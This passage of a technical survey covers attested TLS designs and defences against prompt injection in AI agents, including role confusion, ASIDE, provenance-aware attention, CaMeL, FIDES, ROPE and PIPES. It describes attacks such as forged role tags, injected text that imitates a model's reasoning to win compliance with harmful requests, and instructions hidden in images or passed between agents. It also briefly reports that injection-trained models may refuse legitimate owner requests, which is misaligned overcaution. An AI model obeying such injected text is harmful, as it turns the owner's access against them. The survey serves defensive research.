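This solves the timing problem. The exporter secret and the application keys both depend on the transcript up to the server's Finished message, so evidence bound to the exporter secret covers the same handshake as the application keys. The machine's evidence is valid only for its own connection, even if an attacker has the signing key, provided that the machine takes the binding value from its own TLS software.

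Attestation after the handshake also handles long connections better. A machine's state can change after the client has checked it, so the client may want new evidence periodically. With exported authenticators, the client can request it on the same connection. The early-attestation draft has no settled way for a server to provide new evidence later. Its options include closing the connection and opening another, or adding a new kind of message to TLS. Critics therefore ask why anyone should build attestation into the handshake if many applications will need it afterwards anyway.

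Early attestation changes TLS itself, which Sardar calls invasive. Later attestation leaves TLS unchanged, but applications have to carry the extra messages and hold back private data until the check succeeds.

The evidence for the later approach is also less complete than the criticism of the earlier one. When Muhammad Usama Sardar announced a version of the design in February 2026, its formal analysis was still in progress. In April he listed no known attacks on it, and in September he and his colleagues wrote that they believed it could reach level 3. That is reasonable given how exporters work, but they have not yet published a proof.

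The two sides of the dispute overlap, since Sheffer, Mihalcea, Fossati and Reddy are authors of both proposals. The IETF has not chosen between them. In late October 2026, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listed both as individual drafts, and the working group had adopted only the document on goals and use cases.

### TLSLatch: attesting the server's key share

Gu and colleagues proposed a different binding in September 2026. Their system, TLSLatch, attests that the server's key share, its half of the current Diffie–Hellman exchange, came from inside the protected machine. A program on the client's computer holds back outgoing data until it has verified this. The connection then continues as normal TLS, without a second layer of encryption. Applications, TLS libraries and certificates don't need to change, which avoids the main drawback of exported authenticators.

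The small numbers from the Station-to-Station example, with modulus 23 and g = 5, show why this works. The client sends 8, and the protected server, whose secret is 15, sends 19. An attacker with the server's stolen signing key could pick its own secret, say 7, and send 17. But the evidence is bound to 19, so the client's program would not release any data. If the attacker forwards 19 instead, the evidence matches, but the attacker doesn't know 15 and can't compute the shared secret.

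Gu and colleagues compare the designs by what an attacker must obtain. One way to mount a relay attack is to copy the secret that lets the protected machine receive data, then use it on an ordinary computer with the credential that identifies the service. When evidence endorses the server's signing key, that key serves as both secret and credential, so an attacker need only steal it once and may be able to use it for as long as it remains in use. In TLSLatch, the signing key still identifies the service, but receiving data requires a separate secret that exists for only one connection.

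The other route needs no copied secret. An attacker who has the service's credential might control a protected machine of their own that the client's policy accepts, and set it up to reveal what it receives. Binding to a key share can't rule this out, because the key share really does come from an accepted machine. The client can defend against this with a stricter policy, such as one that accepts only machines authorised by the service provider rather than every genuine machine from the hardware maker. How much this helps depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get that authorisation.

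TLSLatch also requires the client's TLS connection to end inside the protected machine. Services that end it at a gateway or load balancer need another layer of encryption from the client to the protected machine, as Alibaba's service has.

Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a server with Hygon's Chinese-made confidential computing hardware and on clients running Linux, Windows and macOS. For 1 KB requests, TLSLatch took 56.9% to 65.5% less time than running the application's own TLS connection inside an attested tunnel. For 64 MB requests, it took 43.8% to 82.4% less time than Alibaba's method with reused application keys. These figures compare TLSLatch with other attested connections on only one make of server hardware, and they don't measure how much slower it is than plain TLS. A batch mode uses one attestation for several connections, but confirms them only after a delay.

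## Marking the source of text inside a language model

In the protocols described so far, software can compare a binding value with the one it expects and stop if they differ, but a language model has no such step. It receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's web page and its own earlier output as one sequence, and its training determines which sentences it acts on. Developers label each part of the sequence with its source, and some researchers have tried to build the labels into the model itself.

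### One sequence with role tags

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model turns each number into a list of values called an embedding and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's values. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

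A chat program or agent has to fit everything into one sequence of text, so it marks each part with role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes five roles. System text holds the developer's standing instructions, and user text holds the owner's requests. The model's private reasoning and its answers each have a role, and tool text is whatever the agent fetches, such as web pages and files. Developers train models to rank system text above user text and to use tool text as information without obeying instructions in it.

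In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the agent's owner. This resembles context splicing, because text that is harmless in one role takes effect in another. For example, "Send me the latest invoice" is ordinary content in an email the agent is summarising, but a command when it comes from the owner. An agent that obeys the email becomes a confused deputy, because it uses the owner's access on behalf of a stranger.

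A relayed login needs the honest client's signature, but an attacker can give an agent instructions without any proof, because the agent doesn't require one and its owner's genuine instructions don't carry one either. Channel binding ties an existing proof to its context, so designers of agents first need a reliable mark of where each piece of text came from.

### Forging a tag and ignoring a tag

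An injection can succeed because the attacker forges a role tag, or because the model acts against a tag that is correct.

If the tags are ordinary text, an attacker can forge them by writing the tag that closes the tool's output, followed by the one that opens the user's turn. Reserved tokens prevent this. Converting outside text never produces their numbers, so a typed copy of a tag becomes a string of ordinary tokens. Only the application can insert the real tags, as long as its programmers handle the conversion correctly and label each source properly.

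Reserved tokens don't force the model to act on the tags, which are just more input. eBay's FIDO server had a similar fault, since it received a signed challenge but never checked its contents. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary models with special tokens around instructions and data, plus a prompt explaining which was which. On one standard test, injected instructions still succeeded 45.6% of the time on average.

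Early defences mostly relied on textual markers, either delimiters around outside text or a random string enclosing it that an attacker couldn't predict. A random marker is harder to forge, but it works only if the model acts on it. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tested both kinds on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Random markers cut the success rate of attacks from 21.3% to 2.1% on one set of tasks but raised it from 17.2% to 26.6% on a set of maths problems.

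Developers then turned to training. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed teaching models an instruction hierarchy, in which text from a more trusted role overrides text from a less trusted one. Later studies found that moving an instruction to a different role often left the output unchanged. Some models had learned to rely on a shortcut, such as the text's position, instead of the meaning of the role tags. These studies examined only outputs, so they couldn't show whether a model had misidentified an instruction's source or identified it correctly and obeyed the instruction anyway.

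### Measuring roles with probes

To separate these explanations, Ye and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something about a token from its internal values in one layer of the model. A probe trained on real conversations would be misleading because user text has user tags and also sounds like a user, so the probe might learn the style instead of the tag.

Ye and colleagues therefore held the content constant. They took passages of non-conversational web text and wrapped each one in all five kinds of tag in turn. Since the words were identical in every version, the probe could learn only the differences that the tags made. For each model, they trained a separate probe on each layer, using 1,250 text sequences, and mostly reported results from the middle layers.

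For a token t with internal values h, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call one of these CoTness, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning:

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h)

Userness and Toolness are the corresponding probabilities for user and tool text.

They first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The words stayed the same while the tags changed:

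| Tags | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's text and the model's answers scored only 3% and 5%, so the probes could distinguish the roles in a real conversation. But removing the tags made almost no difference. Even when user tags surrounded everything, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%.

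Ye and colleagues then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' text into tool tags, where a command that an attacker hides in a web page would also appear. Across four open models, the text's average Userness was still 76% to 88%, and its Toolness never exceeded 20%. They call this role confusion: when style and tag conflict, the models' internal values mostly follow the style.

In system text, the probability that the probe assigned to the system role fell steadily with a token's position in the sequence, and inserting system tags did not raise it. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains why long system prompts have less influence towards the end.

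The paper's conclusion that role boundaries dissolve inside the model is somewhat stronger than its measurements support. A probe picks out one pattern per role, and information about the tag could survive in a pattern it doesn't measure. Zverev and colleagues trained probes on prompts designed to rule out clues from individual words, and in ordinary models these probes reliably separated instructions from data after several layers. The two studies used different models and texts, but together they suggest that a model can contain information about a text's source without acting on it.

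### Role confusion and attack success

Ye and colleagues also designed an attack to exploit the confusion. It adds a passage to a user message or web page. The passage imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that the request is acceptable. They tested the attack on six OpenAI models: two gpt-oss models, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5.

On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the models complied at most 4% of the time with the plain requests or with standard attacks. With forged reasoning, the gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the GPT-5 models complied 17% to 52% of the time. In another test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a command to upload the file. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56%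 to 70% of the time.

The style of the forged passages mattered much more than the quality of their arguments. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. When another model rephrased the passages to keep the argument but remove the target's typical reasoning style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

The probe scores changed in the same way. Forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, and rephrasing the forged text lowered its average to 29%. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts, with and without rephrasing, by the CoTness of the forged text. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

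For ordinary injections into agents, the researchers kept one command fixed and varied the text around it using 212 templates. They measured the Userness of the command alone, excluding the template and the rest of the page. Across 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Templates that claimed the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Even among these, attacks with higher Userness succeeded more often.

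The scores come from the input, before the model writes its reply, so a probe might one day serve as an alarm. The evidence that confusion causes the attacks to succeed is a little weaker. An attack's style has a large effect on its success, but the experiments showed this by changing the wording, not the model's internal values directly. The wording might also influence the model in ways the probe doesn't capture. Ye and colleagues probed four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger models to future work.

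They argue that models which resist injections have mostly memorised known attacks. This can work well against familiar attacks, but a model that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file may also refuse a legitimate one from its owner, substituting its own judgement of what looks dangerous for the owner's authority.

### ASIDE: a different embedding for data

If a passage's style can override a tag at its edge, one remedy is to mark every token in the passage. ASIDE does this by giving each token one embedding when it appears in an instruction and another when it appears in data. The application determines which embedding is used. For instance, an email program can treat the contents of all emails as data.

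The data embedding is a rotated copy of the ordinary one. ASIDE takes the values in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the data embeddings keep the same relations to one another. The method adds no parameters, and developers can apply it to an existing model with some further training. An attacker who controls only the text can't undo the rotation.

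Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks among them. They tested the models by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. ASIDE raised the score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points over ordinary models with special tokens, and mostly left answer quality unchanged.

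Averaged over the six models, it also reduced the success of indirect injections:

| Test | Special tokens and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The attack success rate against Qwen3 8B fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on the in-distribution StruQ test, but the rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2% on the out-of-distribution one.

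Zverev and colleagues also gave the injected words their instruction embeddings while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and the model followed the injection almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself affects whether the model follows an instruction.

An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to each embedding instead of rotating it. The mark was perfectly clear in the first layer, but in later layers a probe could separate instructions from data no better than in an ordinary model. On average, ISE barely reduced the success of attacks. A mark at the input therefore may not last long enough to influence the answer.

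The ASIDE experiments cover single exchanges in which the application knows in advance which text is instruction and which is data. Agents often work over many turns, and a user may paste a document and a request into the same message.

### Provenance-aware transformers

Zhang and colleagues' design controls how information moves between sources. The application gives every token one of four labels, which they call rings:

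| Ring | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | Operator's system prompt |
| 1 | Model's own earlier output |
| 2 | User's input and other permitted content |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content |

They add three components to the model. An origin embedding, a learned vector for each ring, goes into the embedding of every token with that label. An origin scale, α, controls its strength, because later steps in the model might otherwise drown it out. For token t with ring r, the model's input is:

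x = token embedding(t) + α · origin embedding(r)

The third component is an origin attention bias. In ordinary attention, each token compares itself with the earlier ones and computes a score for each, and a higher score lets more information through. Zhang and colleagues add a number that depends only on the two rings:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here qᵢ is a list of numbers describing the information relevant to token i, kⱼ is a list describing the information in token j, and d is the length of each list. All the layers share the table B, which has 16 entries. Before the final training stage, 14 entries are set to zero and the other two to a large negative value, −δ. These two apply when the model's output or the user's text attends to untrusted text. The entry for user text blocks an indirect route, in which content from an untrusted passage reaches the output through user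 text that follows the passage.

Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so subtracting δ from a token's score divides its weight by e^δ relative to the others. Zhang and colleagues treat δ as a setting to tune and don't publish a value. A δ of 10 would shrink the relative weight by a factor of about 22,000.

Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ring-labelled examples of conversation, exam questions, mathematics and code to teach the model to work with the new components. Two extra penalties push the embeddings for system and user text in different directions and make the system embedding larger. The second stage teaches the model to ignore Ring 3. It uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain an injection, and the correct answer is always the one the model should give without the injection.

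Zhang and colleagues compared the result with other defences on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks. The models in the last two rows were trained on the same second-stage examples, but only the last has the new components. The SEP test resembles those examples, while the other tests use different tasks and styles of injection.

| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
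|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| Delimiters | 11.7 | 9.0 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| SecAlign, trained to prefer safe answers | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Training without the new components | 0.8 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Training with the new components | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training alone did nearly as well on familiar attacks, but the new components helped with unfamiliar ones. The difference was largest on Mistral 7B, where the attack success rate on PI-Attack was 17.8% without them and 0.03% with them.

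Two further tests used adaptive attackers with full access to the model's weights, who ran 2,000 steps of automated search for text that would get past the defence. With one search method, the attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original model, 3.2% after training alone and 1.4% with the new components. With the other, the rates in the results table are 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6%, but the paper's text gives 47.8% for the original model and 0.9% with the new components. The attacker can't change a ring label by rewording the text, but the wording could still overcome the defence in a few cases.

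The attention bias provides most of the protection. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the finished Llama model, attacks succeeded between 67.6% and 89.7% of the time, far more often than with the bias intact. This is a harsh test because the model was trained with the bias, but the result fits the earlier finding that adding a vector to the embeddings offers little protection. Skipping the first training stage hardly affected security but made the answers much worse. In comparisons with the original Llama model's answers, the full design won 48.8% of the time and the version without the first stage won 28.7%.

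### The cost of ignoring untrusted text

Zhang and colleagues' training examples make the task easier than it would be in practice. Each injection sits inside a document with a Ring 2 label, and only the injected words carry the Ring 3 label. The SEP test comes from the same kind of data. A real application can usually label a web page as external, but can't pick out which sentence in it an attacker wrote.

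If the application labels the whole page Ring 3, the model suppresses the page's legitimate content too, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent asked to summarise the page can't do so. If the application labels the page Ring 2, an injection inside it has the same status as the user's own text. Zhang and colleagues propose finer divisions between sources, or weaker suppression combined with a separate detector. The comparison of answers doesn't measure this loss of legitimate content, because it uses open-ended requests rather than tasks that depend on untrusted documents.

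A finite bias only makes untrusted text less influential, so it is not the architectural guarantee the paper describes. An infinite δ would guarantee, within the model, that the answer could depend on the length of the untrusted text but not on its content, as long as no system text came after it. The application could, however, achieve nearly the same thing by deleting the text. ASIDE, by contrast, still lets the model use the data in full, but injections succeed more often.

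A server that checks channel binding can reject a login without using anything in it, but an agent has to let a web page influence its answer while preventing the page from controlling its actions. The same layers of the model handle both tasks.

### Injection rates of current models

The experiments above used small or older models. The laboratories publish their own tests of newer models in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Anthropic's cards have been the most detailed. According to VentureBeat, its card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 covered injections in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and included results for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, on attacks through connected services, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

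The figures in this table come from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder (including in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). The tests differ, so most rows are not directly comparable.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% after 200 attempts |
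| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and reported that the model's largest improvement in agent safety over Opus 4.8 was its resistance to injection. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gave results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included. Anthropic also cautioned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

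TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model had a low failure rate against attacks typed directly into a chat, but higher rates against those that came through tools and outside content.

Some of these figures include safeguards outside the model's weights. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A low attack success rate for a product therefore doesn't show that its model can reliably tell one source from another.

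Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can publish many pages or send many emails. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts, close to the reported 33.6%, and 99% after 100 attempts, well above the reported 63%. Repetition still helps the attacker a lot, but less than independence would predict, evidently because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

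None of these results is a guarantee. Zero successes in the 129 browser scenarios would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if future attacks resembled those tested. Real attackers also adapt to the defence. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. An injection test covers only the attacks that somebody tried, unlike the ProVerif proofs for TLS, which covered every message an attacker in the formal model could construct. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers also rely on controls outside the language model, such as policy checks on tool calls.

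## Enforcing the source of text outside the model

A policy check on a tool call can do more if it considers where the call's contents came from. Ordinary software can record the source of each piece of text on arrival, keep that record as the agent works, and check it before a tool sends a message or moves money. An injected instruction may still fool the language model into proposing a harmful action, but the software blocks it. This method, called information-flow control, is much older than language models. It is harder to apply to agents because their data passes through a model, and the model's output doesn't show which input it came from.

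### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted the standard scheme to agents. Each value carries two labels. The integrity label records who may have influenced the value, and in the simplest version it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the software computes a new value from x and y, it combines their labels cautiously:

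integrity(new) = trusted, if x and y are both trusted; otherwise untrusted

readers(new) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If a stranger could have written either document, the summary is untrusted.

Before a tool runs, the software compares the labels with a policy. One common policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Another allows a message only if all its recipients may read everything in it. The second policy stops a hijacked agent from sending a confidential file to an outsider, though it doesn't prevent the injection itself.

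The software stores the labels separately from the text, so an attacker can't change them by imitating the user's style, as in role confusion.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It combines labels with an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

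- The privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts the information that the plan asks for. It has no access to tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the policies at each tool call.

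Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. In an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan has three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

If someone has posted an instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged model never receives the post, so the post can't add a step to the plan.

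An attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. The plan would run as written and send the message to the wrong person. The labels are meant to stop this attack. The address came from the channel, which anyone can write in, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks step 3, even when the address is correct.

### CaMeL's results

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and 195 of the 629 tasks in which it was under attack. The SecureClaw system completed 59 ordinary tasks and 356 under attack, but some attacks on it succeeded. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks in its tests.

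*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of utility in CaMeL's AgentDojo evaluations as comparatively modest. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. The choice of policies probably explains part of the disagreement. With the checks off, an attacker still can't add steps to the plan but can supply false values to existing steps.

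CaMeL did worst on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn with four models, and it completed no tasks, even without an attack. A plan made in advance is a poor fit for such tasks. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in John's email, the privileged model has to write the plan without seeing the email. The plan can branch on the email's contents, but the model has to think of every branch beforehand.

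### Later improvements

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, because each agent treats the message it receives from another as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no additional policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to go to Julie on Slack. In the applicant database, an attacker had hidden an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

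The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the injection, into its request to a third agent that sends notifications. The third agent's privileged model read the injection as part of its user's request and added the email to its plan. This is a context-splicing attack because text with no authority in one agent's context gained authority in another's.

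The repair, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted values between agents separately, and the receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap that multi-CaMeL closes. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

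CaMeL also detects a forbidden action only when the plan reaches it, perhaps after a lot of work. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. One of its rules is that no path may call the payment tool with a recipient or amount that came from untrusted data. If CaMeLoT finds a path that breaks this rule, it sends the path to the privileged model, which can try to write a better plan.

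Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's labelling. In one, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret condition makes the program change it, but not when the condition makes the program skip the change. Anyone who later sees the variable's value can work out whether the program changed it. An attacker can't write CaMeL's plan, so exploiting this leak would require the privileged model to produce such code itself.

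Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that its labels track these flows. An agent written in it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with policy checks off.

Other projects extend the method to new settings. *SPA* (2026) stores labels with saved data, so that text untrusted in one request remains untrusted in the next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. There, attackers who altered a screenshot's pixels could still mislead the quarantined model, even when a second model checked its answers.

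*SoK* (2026), a survey, notes that CaMeL still relies on a trustworthy user request and correct policies, and that actions that are each permitted may still do harm in combination.

### Paraphrase and the conservative rule

A program that copies an account number from a file into a payment can also copy the label that records the number's source. A language model might instead summarise the file, reword a date, or choose one tool over another because of a sentence it read. Searching the output for matching text would miss many of these influences.

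*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a system that infers whether untrusted text influenced an agent's later action. In 400 test scenarios, it missed 13 cases of influence and raised 16 false alarms. In some of the missed cases, the untrusted text had changed what the agent did but left little trace in the wording. That accuracy may be enough for investigating an incident afterwards, but an attacker could look for the kinds of influence the system misses.

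The safer choice is to assume that everything in a model's input influenced its output, so any untrusted input makes the output untrusted. Under this rule, an agent that reads one stranger's email cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the conversation, even if the email was harmless.

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo and OpenAI's GPT-4o to measure how much enforcing the rule reduces completion of ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage completed. FIDES, their own system, applies the same rule but keeps untrusted text away from the main model where possible.

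| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks, none succeeded against either agent, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. The checks affected travel tasks least because the policy allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted data as long as they didn't leak anything confidential.

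The conservative rule blocks more than it needs to because untrusted text often cannot influence a dangerous action. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined 353 cases in which a program inserts outside text into a model's prompt and later uses the answer in a sensitive operation. An attacker who controlled the text could influence the operation in only 110 of them, but the rule would treat all 353 as dangerous.

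FIDES reduces the loss by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The model can then forward an email without reading it. To learn something about the email, it can ask a quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, which leaves an attacker almost no room to pass on an instruction. But an attacker can still do harm by causing a false "yes" if the question is whether to pay someone.

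A system can also let someone declare a value trusted after checking it. Garby and colleagues' language has an explicit command for this, so that a reviewer can find every place where it happens. *Causality Laundering* (2026) treats the question of who or what can safely make this decision as an open problem, because the checker must be outside the language model and hard to manipulate.

### Labelling text as a tool decodes it

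The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an email contains a company logo with an instruction hidden in its pixels or metadata. A scanner that looks for suspicious text finds nothing. Later, one of the agent's tools decodes the image, and the instruction enters the conversation as ordinary tool output.

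A defence called decode-time provenance binding labels text as untrusted when a tool decodes it. The software that handles MCP calls creates a record of the text, the tool, the label and any earlier records the text depends on. It protects the record with a MAC and gives the agents only a reference to it. It also keeps its own list of the untrusted items that have entered each agent's context. Before any sensitive call, it traces the records behind the call and checks the list.

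The MAC stops a compromised agent from changing "untrusted" to "trusted" when it passes a record to another machine. It doesn't stop the agent from taking a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated file and attaching it to a call that the hidden instruction prompted, which is context splicing applied to the labels themselves. The list prevents this by showing that untrusted text has entered the agent's context. When Yocam and colleagues removed this tracking, the attack succeeded.

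The defence blocked all 24 hidden instructions in the test, while a keyword scanner missed 15. A simpler system with unsigned labels also blocked all 24, so the MAC matters only if a compromised agent passes labels to another machine. The experiment was small, with one logo and a model of half a billion parameters. The defence also needs a complete list of decoding tools, because it treats the output of any tool missing from the list as trusted. The defence can't follow text that an agent paraphrases and sends through a channel the software doesn't monitor.

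### ROPE: a source rule for each parameter

ROPE, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, checks just before an action whether each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, appears word for word in a source that the task allows. This avoids tracking text through the model.

A language model chooses the rules at the start, when it has seen only the user's request and trusted account information. Depending on the task, a value may have to come from:

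- the request itself
- a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named
- a protected field in the user's own records, such as past transactions

For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to Lily, the agent may use the address from Lily's authenticated email but not one from a web page presented as hers. Ordinary code makes the comparison and requires a complete match, so a mention of mybank.com in a trusted source does not authorise bank.com.

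With exact matching, an attacker can't make a forbidden value acceptable by rewording an injection, but the check also rejects legitimate values that the agent has reworded or calculated. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could have written never reaches a parameter protected by such a source rule. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly and that developers have listed every sensitive parameter.

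Across AgentDyn and AgentDojo, 51 attacks still succeeded. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which involves no tool. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, into a message to a permitted recipient. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in from text that an attacker could write.

The results also depend on which model chooses the rules. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 0.3% of AgentDyn attacks succeeded when Claude Opus 4.8 chose the rules and 5.8% when the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash did. Forbidding the model to loosen the default rules reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks with the cheaper models, compared with 36.7% with Opus.

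### PIPES: screening what the agent reads

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. In an example from *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. A restaurant rated 3.9 writes in its own description that the platform has raised its rating to 4.9. The agent treats this as true and orders there, and the order passes a check because it appears to match the request.

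PIPES divides each tool response into parts by source and screens them before the agent reads them. It removes any part that contains something unexpected in that position or contradicts a more trusted source. For instance, a restaurant may describe its food, but only the platform may state the restaurant's rating. PIPES doesn't remove text merely because its source is untrusted, which helps the agent still complete ordinary tasks.

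A language model does this screening, so PIPES offers no guarantee like ROPE's. Kariyappa and colleagues tested it against an attacker that could see the screening model's reasoning and had ten attempts at each task. The table shows results for all three systems, but the tests differ too much to rank the systems.

| System and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Ordinary tasks without it | Ordinary tasks with it |
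|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode-time binding, 24 hidden instructions | 100% | 0% | Not reported | 2 of 3 |
| ROPE, AgentDyn, four models | 37.4–61.8% | 0.2–0.3% | 36.7–65.0% | 21.7–45.0% |
| PIPES, AgentDyn and VitaBench, Gemma 4 31B | 84.7% | 2.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| PIPES, AgentDyn and VitaBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 1.1% | 84.0% | 86.5% |

VitaBench simulates deliveries, travel bookings and other services, and gives credit for partly completed tasks. PIPES's small rises in the last column could easily be due to chance.

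### Paying the attached invoice

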